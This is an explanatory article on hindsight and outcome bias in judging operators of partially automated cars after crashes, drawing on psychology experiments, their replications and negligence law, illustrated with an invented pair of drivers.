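# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging operators of automated systems after accidents

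## What is being judged when an operator of automation is blamed

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable, or more likely beforehand, after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it ended badly, even when the person rating it has all the information the decision maker had. Both are relevant to accidents with automated systems because many of these systems have an operator (or supervisor) whose job is to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. After an accident, investigators, judges and jurors who know the outcome must decide what the operator could have foreseen and whether they were at fault.

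Researchers disagree about how much the outcome should count when judging an operator. Many psychologists treat its influence as a distortion, a view that goes back to experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want investigators to reconstruct the situation as the operator saw it. They start from local rationality, the principle that people act in ways that make sense given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. Others argue that a bad outcome provides some legitimate evidence about what the operator did. Some of this disagreement comes from treating different questions as one, and a simple invented case helps to separate them.

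### Two drivers

Mara and Joel drive the same model of car along the same motorway, an hour apart on a dry afternoon. Both use partial automation, which steers and holds the speed for long periods but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. On the same bend, each looks down for three seconds to find a dropped pair of sunglasses, travelling about 83 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Meanwhile, the software loses track of a worn lane marking and the car drifts onto the hard shoulder. Mara looks up, finds the shoulder empty and steers back. Joel hits and kills a man who is changing a tyre. The bend had hidden the shoulder from both drivers until after they looked down.

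Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń use the example of Frank and Su, who both drive to work alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. Blaming Frank more violates a principle that Kneer and Skoczeń take from Kant, that people are morally responsible only for what they control. Unlike Frank and Su, who did nothing wrong, Mara and Joel both looked away, so both deserve some blame, and the puzzle is whether Joel deserves more.

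Someone judging Joel may be asking how likely the harm was, whether he could have foreseen it, or whether it was careless to look down. The likelihood depends on the road, the software and the chance that somebody is standing on the shoulder, not on Joel's state of mind. Foreseeability is how far a person in his position could have anticipated the harm, and it can differ from likelihood. If the manufacturer's engineers knew that the software often loses worn markings on bends and told nobody, the harm was more likely than any driver had reason to think. Kneer and Skoczeń likewise distinguish objective probability from subjective probability, which is the probability as it appears from the agent's own position.

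Whether Joel was careless also depends on what he would have had to give up to avoid the risk. A driver who looks down for three seconds to read a warning light runs the same risk as one who looks down for as long to find sunglasses, but has a better reason.

Mara and Joel should get the same answers to all three questions, since everything up to the drift was the same, but in practice nobody is likely to ask Mara.

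### How the two biases differ

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes hindsight bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. Suppose a juror would have thought a crash on that bend very unlikely, but after hearing about the man's death, thinks anyone could have seen the danger. The juror has changed an estimate of how likely the crash was, but has not yet judged Joel.

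Outcome bias affects how jurors judge Joel. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) describe two ways that knowing the outcome can affect how people rate a decision. It may lead them, through hindsight bias, to judge that harm was more probable, and so to rate the decision lower. Or it may lower the rating directly. The direct effect can be isolated by telling jurors the probability of a death, making sure they accept the figure, and asking them how well each driver behaved. If they still rate Joel lower, the cause is outcome bias.

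Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, describe hindsight bias as a cognitive effect and outcome bias as an evaluative one. In their example, a patient dies during a risky operation. Hindsight bias would make the death seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias would make the surgeon seem less competent. They add that outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad, while hindsight bias requires only that the judge know the result. Someone who learns that Mara got home safely can also show hindsight bias, by deciding that a short glance was never going to hurt anyone.

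Whether a harsher view of Joel after the crash counts as bias depends on who knows what. Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information, which only the decision maker had, from judge information, which only the evaluator has, and joint information, which both share. In the invented case, the crash is judge information and everything else is joint, so the crash can reveal nothing further about the quality of Joel's decision. A real Joel would also have actor information, such as how long he looked down, and the crash would then be a clue to the quality of his decision. Baron and Hershey accept this, writing that if an evaluator knows only that a space shuttle was lost, a bad decision is a reasonable first hypothesis.

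For this reason, some researchers prefer the neutral term "outcome effect" for any measured difference in judgment that the outcome causes, whether or not it is an error. Blank and colleagues hold that "bias" is the right word to the degree that people give the outcome too much weight relative to other information about the decision.

### The components of hindsight bias

*How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) divides hindsight bias into distorted memory of one's own forecast, the impression that the event was necessary or inevitable, and the impression that it was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs phrase these respectively as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

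Suppose the car belongs to Joel's employer, whose fleet manager wrote a year ago that the chance of a serious crash was 5 percent. After the crash, she remembers writing 20 percent. This is memory distortion, which anyone can detect by checking her memo. She may also think that with this software and that bend somebody was bound to get hit, which is an impression of inevitability. Or she may feel that she saw it coming all along, which is an impression of foreseeability. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes inevitability as a judgment about the situation and foreseeability as a judgment about one's own thinking.

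The distinction matters for Joel because the two impressions can have opposite effects on how he is judged. His three seconds explain less of the crash if it was bound to happen, but he looks worse if anyone could have seen it coming. Foreseeability also has slightly different meanings in psychology and law. The fleet manager believes that she knew the crash would happen. That doesn't establish that Joel, sitting in the car, should have known, but people can infer one from the other without noticing.

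Joel may err the other way. Groß and Bayen discuss the idea that people play down how foreseeable a bad event was ("I didn't see it coming") when they partly controlled it, to blame themselves less. The evidence for such self-protection is mixed.

Researchers have not settled how closely the components of hindsight bias are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with foreseeability at the top, so that a belief at one level can spread to the levels below, but they call the evidence for this scheme sparse. Blank and colleagues regard the components as separable and partly independent. If they are right, a study of how people misremember their own forecasts may be of little help in predicting how a jury will judge what an operator could foresee.

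### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a risk they should have recognised. The standard is ex ante, meaning that conduct is judged by what was knowable before the event. An ex post judgment also uses what came to light afterwards, including the outcome. Roese and Vohs note that the law of many nations allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. If engineers find the fault in the car's software log a month after the crash, the log helps to establish what the car did, but it is not evidence that Joel should have expected the fault.

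The American judge Learned Hand (1947) expressed the standard as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about an absent watcher. In January 1944 a group of barges broke loose from a pier in Manhattan. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak. Hand decided that the attendant's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, because the men who checked the mooring lines would have ignored him anyway. But he found that it contributed to the sinking, and reduced what the barge's owner could recover for that part of the loss.

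Whether the absence was a fault depended, for Hand, on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The danger of leaving a barge unattended varies with place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. The burden of keeping someone aboard also counts, and Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that someone should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight, in a harbour so busy that careless handling could reasonably be expected.

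In *UDR Texas Properties, L.P. v. Alan Petrie* (2017), the Texas judge Don Willett compares Hand's inequality with the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The Restatement lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as primary factors. Because severity as well as likelihood is limited to what was foreseeable, *L* is the harm a driver could expect from a drifting car, regardless of the harm the car then did. Willett doubts that Hand's probability differs much from foreseeability, and in ordinary cases perhaps it does not. It does differ for the defect that the engineers kept to themselves, because the driver could not have foreseen it, and there the Restatement's wording favours the driver.

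Invented numbers show how much the verdict depends on *P*. If a three-second glance has one chance in 100 million of ending in a death, and a court values the death at $10 million, then *P* × *L* is 10 cents. If leaving the sunglasses on the floor until the next exit is a nuisance worth 50 cents, the precaution costs more than the risk, and neither driver is negligent. But suppose a juror knows about the dead man and therefore puts the chance at one in 10 million. For this juror *P* × *L* is one dollar, and Joel is negligent. The juror has applied the legal test correctly, but to a probability that hindsight has multiplied by ten. A juror with only outcome bias would accept the 10-cent figure and still condemn Joel.

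The law does openly treat the two drivers differently on another point. A negligence claim requires an injury caused by the carelessness, so nobody can sue Mara over a drift that hurt no one. Joel may owe damages even if he was no more careless than she was.

Kneer and Skoczeń use the grades of fault in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. In their summary, a person is negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial risk, and reckless if they were aware of such a risk and took it without justification. If the car had flashed a warning about worn markings and Joel had read it before looking down, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless.

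A legislature can also change what the person in the car is legally responsible for. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who is in position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. Subject to conditions and exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Parliament provided for this part of the Act to come into force later. Mara and Joel could not rely on it in any case, because partial automation still requires them to monitor the driving.

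### Safety investigations and trials

Joel's crash could lead to a safety investigation, a civil suit and a criminal prosecution. In the civil suit, a court decides whether he must compensate the dead man's family, and in the prosecution, whether the state may punish him. Both assign fault, while a safety investigation aims to prevent future crashes.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (2022) investigates accidents through fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties. It determines one or more probable causes and issues recommendations. Under its rules, it does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. State and local agencies may investigate the same accident, but they take no part in determining probable cause.

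Congress has also barred the use of any part of a Board accident report in a suit for damages over the accident. The matching federal regulation applies this bar to the report that contains the Board's determinations, including probable cause, and defines the factual report separately.

Other investigation systems also separate prevention from blame. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that prevention is the sole objective of international aviation investigations under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention. Section 61 of the British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, also enacted to take effect later, provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce risks, and states that establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose".

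A safety investigator would want to know why the software lost the marking, and whether the car could have detected Joel's glance and sounded an alarm. Mara's drift is as useful to that inquiry as Joel's, though it may never come up at Joel's trial.

The two kinds of inquiry also differ in how they may use hindsight. Roese and Vohs argue that knowledge gained from an outcome is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but liable to mislead when they use it to judge someone who lacked it. An investigator who recommends better lane detection is applying that knowledge to future plans. The same investigator may be using it to judge Joel when writing that he failed to notice an obvious hazard, and the rule against assigning blame does not by itself prevent this.

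### How experiments compare the two drivers

To measure these effects, experimenters give people cases like Mara's and Joel's. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, as a jury hears only Joel's case. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees all versions, which makes small effects easier to tell from chance. Baron and Hershey point out that this design also shrinks the effects, because participants may remember their earlier answers. Kneer and Skoczeń add that participants who see both versions can reflect on whether the outcome should matter at all. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread), so a *d* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

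## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

The view that knowing the outcome distorts judgment rests largely on two sets of experiments. In work published in 1975, Fischhoff measured how likely an event seemed to people who did or did not know it had happened. In work published in 1988, Baron and Hershey measured how people rated a decision after learning how it turned out. Neither set of experiments involved automation or a court. Other researchers have tested separately whether such effects carry over to findings of negligence.

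### Fischhoff's three experiments

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One described a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raiding tactics, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. Other accounts covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

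In the first experiment, one group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a final sentence reporting one of the endings as true, which was false for three of the four groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending. Students gave each ending a higher probability, on average, if they had been told it was true. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8 percent in the group given no ending and 57.2 percent in the group told that the British won. The estimate for a Gurka victory was 21.3 percent in the group given no ending and 38.4 percent in the group told of one. For each kind of stalemate, the estimate was about 15 points higher in the group told of it.

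Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability when they read that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Only about 2 percent of students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent. The less likely an ending had seemed, the more its odds grew. That could matter for accidents, which few people expect, although even the least likely ending in these experiments started at 6.3 percent, far above the chance of a crash on an ordinary drive.

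The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the statement about officers learning caution averaged 5.78 for those who read that the British won, 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkas won, and 4.28 for those who read no ending. An investigator may similarly pick out the worn lane marking on Joel's bend as the obvious warning sign, even though it was one of many things in view before the crash.

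These students may have had no reason to ignore the ending, because Fischhoff had asked for probabilities in the light of the passage, and for four of the groups the passage included the ending. In his second experiment he therefore asked 80 students, all of whom had read an ending, to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The instruction made little difference. Their estimates for the reported ending were on average 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it. Without the instruction the gap had been 10.8 points, and the decrease could have been due to chance.

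The third experiment comes closest to judging an operator. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had read an ending put the others' estimates for it 8.7 points higher, on average, than students who had not. They also expected the others to have seen the relevance of facts that they themselves found relevant only in hindsight. Anyone deciding what Joel could have foreseen has the same task of working out how the road looked to someone who did not know a crash was coming.

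Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome has changed their judgment. He acknowledged that the students in the second experiment might instead have noticed the influence but been unable to undo it. Either explanation would be a problem for a juror who promises to disregard the outcome. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he still describes the bias as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's view of the world.

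### Whether the shift is an error

A higher estimate after the event need not be a mistake. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkas. After learning of another Gurka victory, the judge may properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurka win above 50 percent. For a unique event, nobody can calculate the right figure. Fischhoff and Beyth were convinced that such increases often reflect a "knew it all along" attitude, but they granted that proving it requires a well-defined model of how the evidence arises, which people judging real events seldom have.

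The second and third experiments partly avoid this difficulty by asking a question with a checkable answer. Students who learned something about colonial wars from the ending should still have been able to say what people unaware of the outcome would think, and Fischhoff could compare their guesses with what such people had written. In the collection *Judgment and Decision Making*, he describes his contribution as devising tasks that demonstrate the bias as distinct from genuine learning. The first experiment alone would not have separated the two. The dispute over whether the shift can be rational is mostly about how much people can learn from an outcome.

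Fischhoff and Beyth applied a similar check to memory. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates, and their answers were compared with the written originals. They remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

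### Baron and Hershey's five studies

No written record can show how good a decision was, so Baron and Hershey told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, along with the outcome. They did this so that participants could not treat the outcome as a clue to hidden carelessness.

In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster found that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Baron and Hershey did not regard this as proof of outcome bias, because people can take a question about responsibility as a question about how much to punish, and there may be good reasons to punish worse harm more severely. They therefore asked about the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

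In the first study, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

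Every student in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated both the success and failure versions of each case. Nearly half the pairs got identical ratings, because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the ratings differed, students rated the success higher almost five times as often as the failure. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven had still rated successes higher, including four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

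The second study repeated the surgery cases with 41 students and a finer scale, from 30 to −30, and added decisions about whether to test for cancer. Good outcomes raised the ratings by 3.5 to 5 points, depending on the kind of case. The effect appeared for patients' decisions as well as physicians', which counts against the idea that students were merely assuming a doctor knew more than the description revealed.

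Real medical cases are usually more complicated than these descriptions, so students might have doubted that they had all the relevant information. Baron and Hershey's third study therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing else to know. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 on the 30-point scale when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings also depended on what would have happened if he had gambled. They rated the choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

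These results could reflect a verbal misunderstanding, since people often call a decision bad when they mean that it ended badly. In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to rate the physician's decision and to predict the physician's future competence, on a scale where 100 meant the most competent in the country. The instructions stated that the physician would not perform the operation and knew nothing more than the students did. When Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of students who said that the outcome should not affect the judgment in question, the outcome still made a small difference of 2.9 points on the 60-point range for the decision and 3.4 points for competence.

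The fifth study used a between-subjects design. In it, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards and that each of them would get $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mixture. In some versions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck holds fewer red cards. The student who lost had therefore decided better than the student who won, but participants tended to favor the winner. Of those who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of those who read about a loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

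Baron and Hershey proposed several reasons for this. People may apply a useful rule, that bad results tend to come from bad decisions, to cases where it doesn't hold. Some participants in the fourth study seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait; one wrote that a good outcome showed the physician had "good luck with his decisions". The outcome may also draw attention to arguments on one side. For example, a death on the operating table may make the risk of dying seem more important. Evidence for this last idea appeared for physicians' decisions in the second study but not for patients' decisions or for testing.

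None of the five studies rules out the objection that participants may not have believed they knew everything the decision maker knew, despite the instructions. Baron and Hershey accepted this possibility, but argued that it would still be a bias if participants had no good reason for their disbelief. The roulette gambles are the hardest of their cases to explain this way.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

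The first study tested only 20 students, so its evidence for this well-known effect was weak. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study's heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version and could continue only after correctly answering questions about it, including what percentage of patients die. Participants rated physicians' decisions 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). For patients' decisions, the difference was *d* = 0.77.

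The original study found effects of *d* = 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases, but Aiyer and colleagues caution against comparing the figures directly, because *d* is calculated differently in the two designs. One would still expect a larger effect from a between-subjects design. The replication covers only one medical story. It also has no group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from criticism of failure and how much from credit for success.

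Their sample also differed from the original in that only 44 people said the outcome definitely or probably should not count, whereas almost all of the few students Baron and Hershey asked said so. Those 44 also rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64), which violated a standard they accepted. Most of the others apparently did not accept that standard, at least after reading one story with one ending. Calling their ratings mistaken depends on Baron and Hershey's argument that the outcome contains no further information about how well the physician thought.

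Researchers who repeated Fischhoff's work got conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication of his second experiment with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60. They also successfully replicated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) with 608 people, with an average *d* of 0.40. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowing the ending. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all their comparisons, *d* was 0.12.

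| Replication | Experiment repeated | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fischhoff's second | 890 | Average *d* of 0.60 |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff's second | 431 | No significant difference; pooled *d* of 0.12 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Part of Baron and Hershey's first | 692 | *d* of 1.10 (physician) and 0.77 (patient) |

The smaller Brazilian sample probably does not explain the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff did in his first experiment, comparing two groups would have had about a 97 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.60, but only about a 12 percent chance of detecting one of 0.12. Their result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as large as Chen and colleagues found, but compatible with a small one.

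The choice of story may matter more. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the average gain for the reported ending works out at about 1 point for the Gurka war and about 12 points for the other three accounts. He could find no reason for the weak Gurka result except sampling error. An effect that varies this much between stories could also vary between countries and translations. Seda and colleagues conclude that the experiment has low replicability, and note that it uses neutral outcomes. A distant war may move readers less than a death on the hard shoulder, but Seda and colleagues' study could not test this.

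An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper. The second failure, by Pinto in 2024, has a similar title to the study by Seda and colleagues and reports its result in almost the same words. The two entries may well describe the same data, so a count of successes and failures would be misleading.

### The size of hindsight bias across studies

In a 1991 meta-analysis, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined the results of 128 studies of hindsight bias. They found a small overall correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Guilbault and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.39. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who do not.

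The two averages are close, and they make it unlikely that hindsight bias is due only to Fischhoff's materials. They also suggest that the usual effect is somewhat smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found when they repeated his second experiment. The meta-analyses disagree about whether experience is related to the bias. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, report that the 1991 analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task. Roese and Vohs note that the later analysis, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no such relation.

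A small average shift in judgment can still change the verdict in a particular case. In the invented calculation for Joel's three-second glance, the precaution was worth taking only if the risk was more than five times the true figure. Doubling the odds, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, would not have changed that verdict, but it would in a case where the true risk was just below the threshold.

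### Why hindsight bias occurs

Fischhoff suggested that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, which changes what the earlier facts mean to them. They can then no longer separate what they knew before from what they have since learned. He also suggested that people may reason backward from the outcome. He observed that someone who solves a maze from the exit may never notice where a person coming from the entrance could get lost.

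Hertwig and colleagues use a more exact model of how knowledge changes, called RAFT, which applies to people recalling their own choices. In their example, Peter bet before the 2000 US election that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush, and later remembered having picked Bush. In the model, Peter compares the candidates on one clue at a time, starting with the one he trusts most, and stops at the first clue that separates them. He does not know which candidate the economy favours. He thinks Gore lacks charisma but has no opinion about Bush's. Neither man is a sitting president, so that clue does not separate them either. The last clue, which party holds the White House, favours Gore.

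Months later Peter has forgotten his bet, so he works through the clues again. By then Bush has won, and Peter has unknowingly filled a gap in his knowledge by inferring from the win that Bush has charisma. That clue now favors Bush before Peter reaches the last clue, so he concludes that he must have chosen Bush. The result has changed the knowledge he uses to reconstruct his bet, rather than overwriting a memory of it. An investigator who is unsure how well Joel's software handled worn markings could infer the answer from the crash in much the same way.

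On this account, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning. Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned the populations of some countries also showed hindsight bias about other countries, while their estimates for new countries improved. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, tested 300 people on the sugar content of foods and again found the bias closely linked to useful learning. This makes the updating look sensible, but it does not help a defendant if the person judging him cannot reconstruct what was known earlier.

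Another explanation for hindsight bias is that people fit events into causal stories. Roese and Vohs report that the better an event fits a coherent story, the more inevitable it seems. Surprising outcomes can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation for them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they fix on the one outcome that occurred and trace a few causes to it, which leaves little room for chance.

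Thinking about what might have been can weaken hindsight bias or strengthen it. Imagining that the hard shoulder was empty can make the crash seem less inevitable. But the thought "if Joel had kept his eyes on the road, the man would be alive" supplies a satisfying cause, and Roese and Vohs find that thoughts like this tend to strengthen the bias.

People also judge how predictable an outcome was by how easily they can explain it. In several experiments, participants who gave two explanations of an outcome showed more hindsight bias than those asked for ten, presumably because two came easily and ten did not. The difference disappeared when experimenters led participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. A short explanation like "he looked away" could make a crash seem foreseeable because it is so easy to think of.

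Motives may also strengthen hindsight bias. Many people dislike the thought that chance governs important events, and Roese and Vohs cite studies in which people with a stronger need for control or closure (a wish for a definite answer) showed more of the bias. They also suggest that the wish to think well of oneself affects bystanders and the people involved in opposite ways. It might lead Joel to play down what he could have foreseen, while bystanders can flatter themselves that they knew. Jurors and investigators are normally bystanders. Such motives can hardly be necessary for the bias, since Fischhoff's students had nothing to gain or fear from a war in Nepal 160 years earlier.

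## How a bad outcome raises judged negligence

A court would have to decide whether Joel was negligent, a question that neither Fischhoff nor Baron and Hershey asked. Researchers who have since asked people about negligence agree that a bad outcome makes the same conduct look more negligent, but they disagree about why and about whether this is a mistake.

### A drawbridge with nobody on duty

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a decision that depended on Hand's inequality. In their story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in those months, so the city must decide whether to pay an operator to stay on through the winter, watch the weather, and raise the bridge if the river threatens to flood. The story resembles a famous lawsuit over an accident described in Temple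 Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. In January 1959, two drifting ships struck a bridge in Buffalo after its tenders arrived too late to raise it.

Each student watched a half-hour slide show with recorded voices. 25 students saw a planning committee's hearing, held before the city had decided whether to employ a bridge operator, and the rest saw a trial. In the trial version, the city had gone without an operator, a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in March, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing the city.

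The same six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both settings. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer warned that ice, debris or loose boats could form a dam. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed four or five cases in 40 years but could not recall the occasions. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The students had to decide on that basis, and the judge told those in the trial setting to use only what the city could have known when it made its choice.

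At the hearing, only 6 of 25 students (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7 percent) held the city liable for not having done so. Students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. A small increase may have been enough to make the city seem negligent, since five dangerous years in 60 is about 8 percent, already close to the threshold.

Another 25 students saw the trial with a warning about hindsight added. Before the evidence, the judge asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come and to consider how wasteful it would then have been to keep someone in a booth all winter. Fourteen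 of these students (56 percent) still found the city liable.

Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have missed the warning or not acted on it. In earlier studies where thinking about other outcomes helped, participants had to give reasons why events might have gone differently or list facts supporting those outcomes. The groups were also very small. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the result is equally compatible with a warning that lowers the share of liability findings by 25 percentage points and one that raises it by 25. The experiment gives no sign that such a warning works, but it could easily have missed a useful effect.

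The main difference between hearing and trial is better supported, although the same calculation, with both trial groups combined, gives a range of about 11 to 54 points for the true gap. Part of the gap may come from the setting, because people may see their task as forecasting at a hearing but as assigning blame at a trial. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that both groups were told to decide on probability alone, and that a defendant would suffer equally whether the setting or hindsight caused the gap. They also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have made findings of liability more common than in court. The students also decided alone, without a jury's discussion.

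It is harder to tell whether higher probability estimates led students to find the city liable, or whether finding it liable led them to give higher estimates. Among students who favoured the precaution, the average estimate was about 16 percent at the hearing and 18 percent at the trial. Among those who opposed it, the averages were 7.0 and 6.5 percent. The outcome therefore made almost no difference to the estimates within each group. Some students may have decided the case first and then chosen an estimate on the side of 10 percent that supported their decision.

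The comparison also doesn't show which group judged the risk from the river more accurately. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people at the hearing may have been wrong, if people tend to underrate disasters that haven't happened yet. But the city had to decide before the winter, and under negligence law courts are supposed to judge that decision by what the city could have known then.

### From probability to blame

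Kneer and Skoczeń examined the steps between the outcome and the verdict separately. In their first experiment, conducted online, 169 Americans read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her seasonal workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings overnight, injuring several workers and killing one of them and his two children.

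Participants first rated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view". They also judged whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe that no flood would come, a proxy for subjective probability. They then said whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

Participants who read that the flood had happened and caused deaths gave harsher answers to every question. They gave higher ratings of negligence (*d* = 0.61), objective probability (*d* = 0.66) and blame (*d* = 0.70). The effect was largest on punishment (*d* = 1.18) and smallest on recklessness (*d* = 0.33). They also thought less of Ms Russel's reasons (*d* = 0.78), even though they had read that nobody had foreseen the downpour.

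Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgment. If people blame Ms Russel more after the flood only because they have come to think she should have seen it coming, then the flood should make no further difference to blame among people who rate her reasons and her negligence alike. They found roughly this, with a remaining effect too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the flood's effect on blame came from people rating her reasons as worse, which led them to judge her more negligent and so blame her more. The flood had no detectable effect on judged negligence except through these ratings of her reasons.

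Participants seem to have blamed Ms Russel for what she ought to have thought, but punished her largely for the deaths. About two thirds of the flood's effect on punishment was direct, meaning that it did not pass through any of the measured judgments. The other third passed through judgments of objective probability and negligence. Participants' view of her reasons played no detectable part.

The same pattern appeared when Kneer and Skoczeń replaced the farmer with a driver. John is testing a recently repaired car and speeds through a junction on a highway that is usually deserted. In one version the junction is empty, and in the other he hits another car and injures its driver. The outcome affected blame through judgments of his reasons and then of his negligence, while about three quarters of its effect on punishment was direct.

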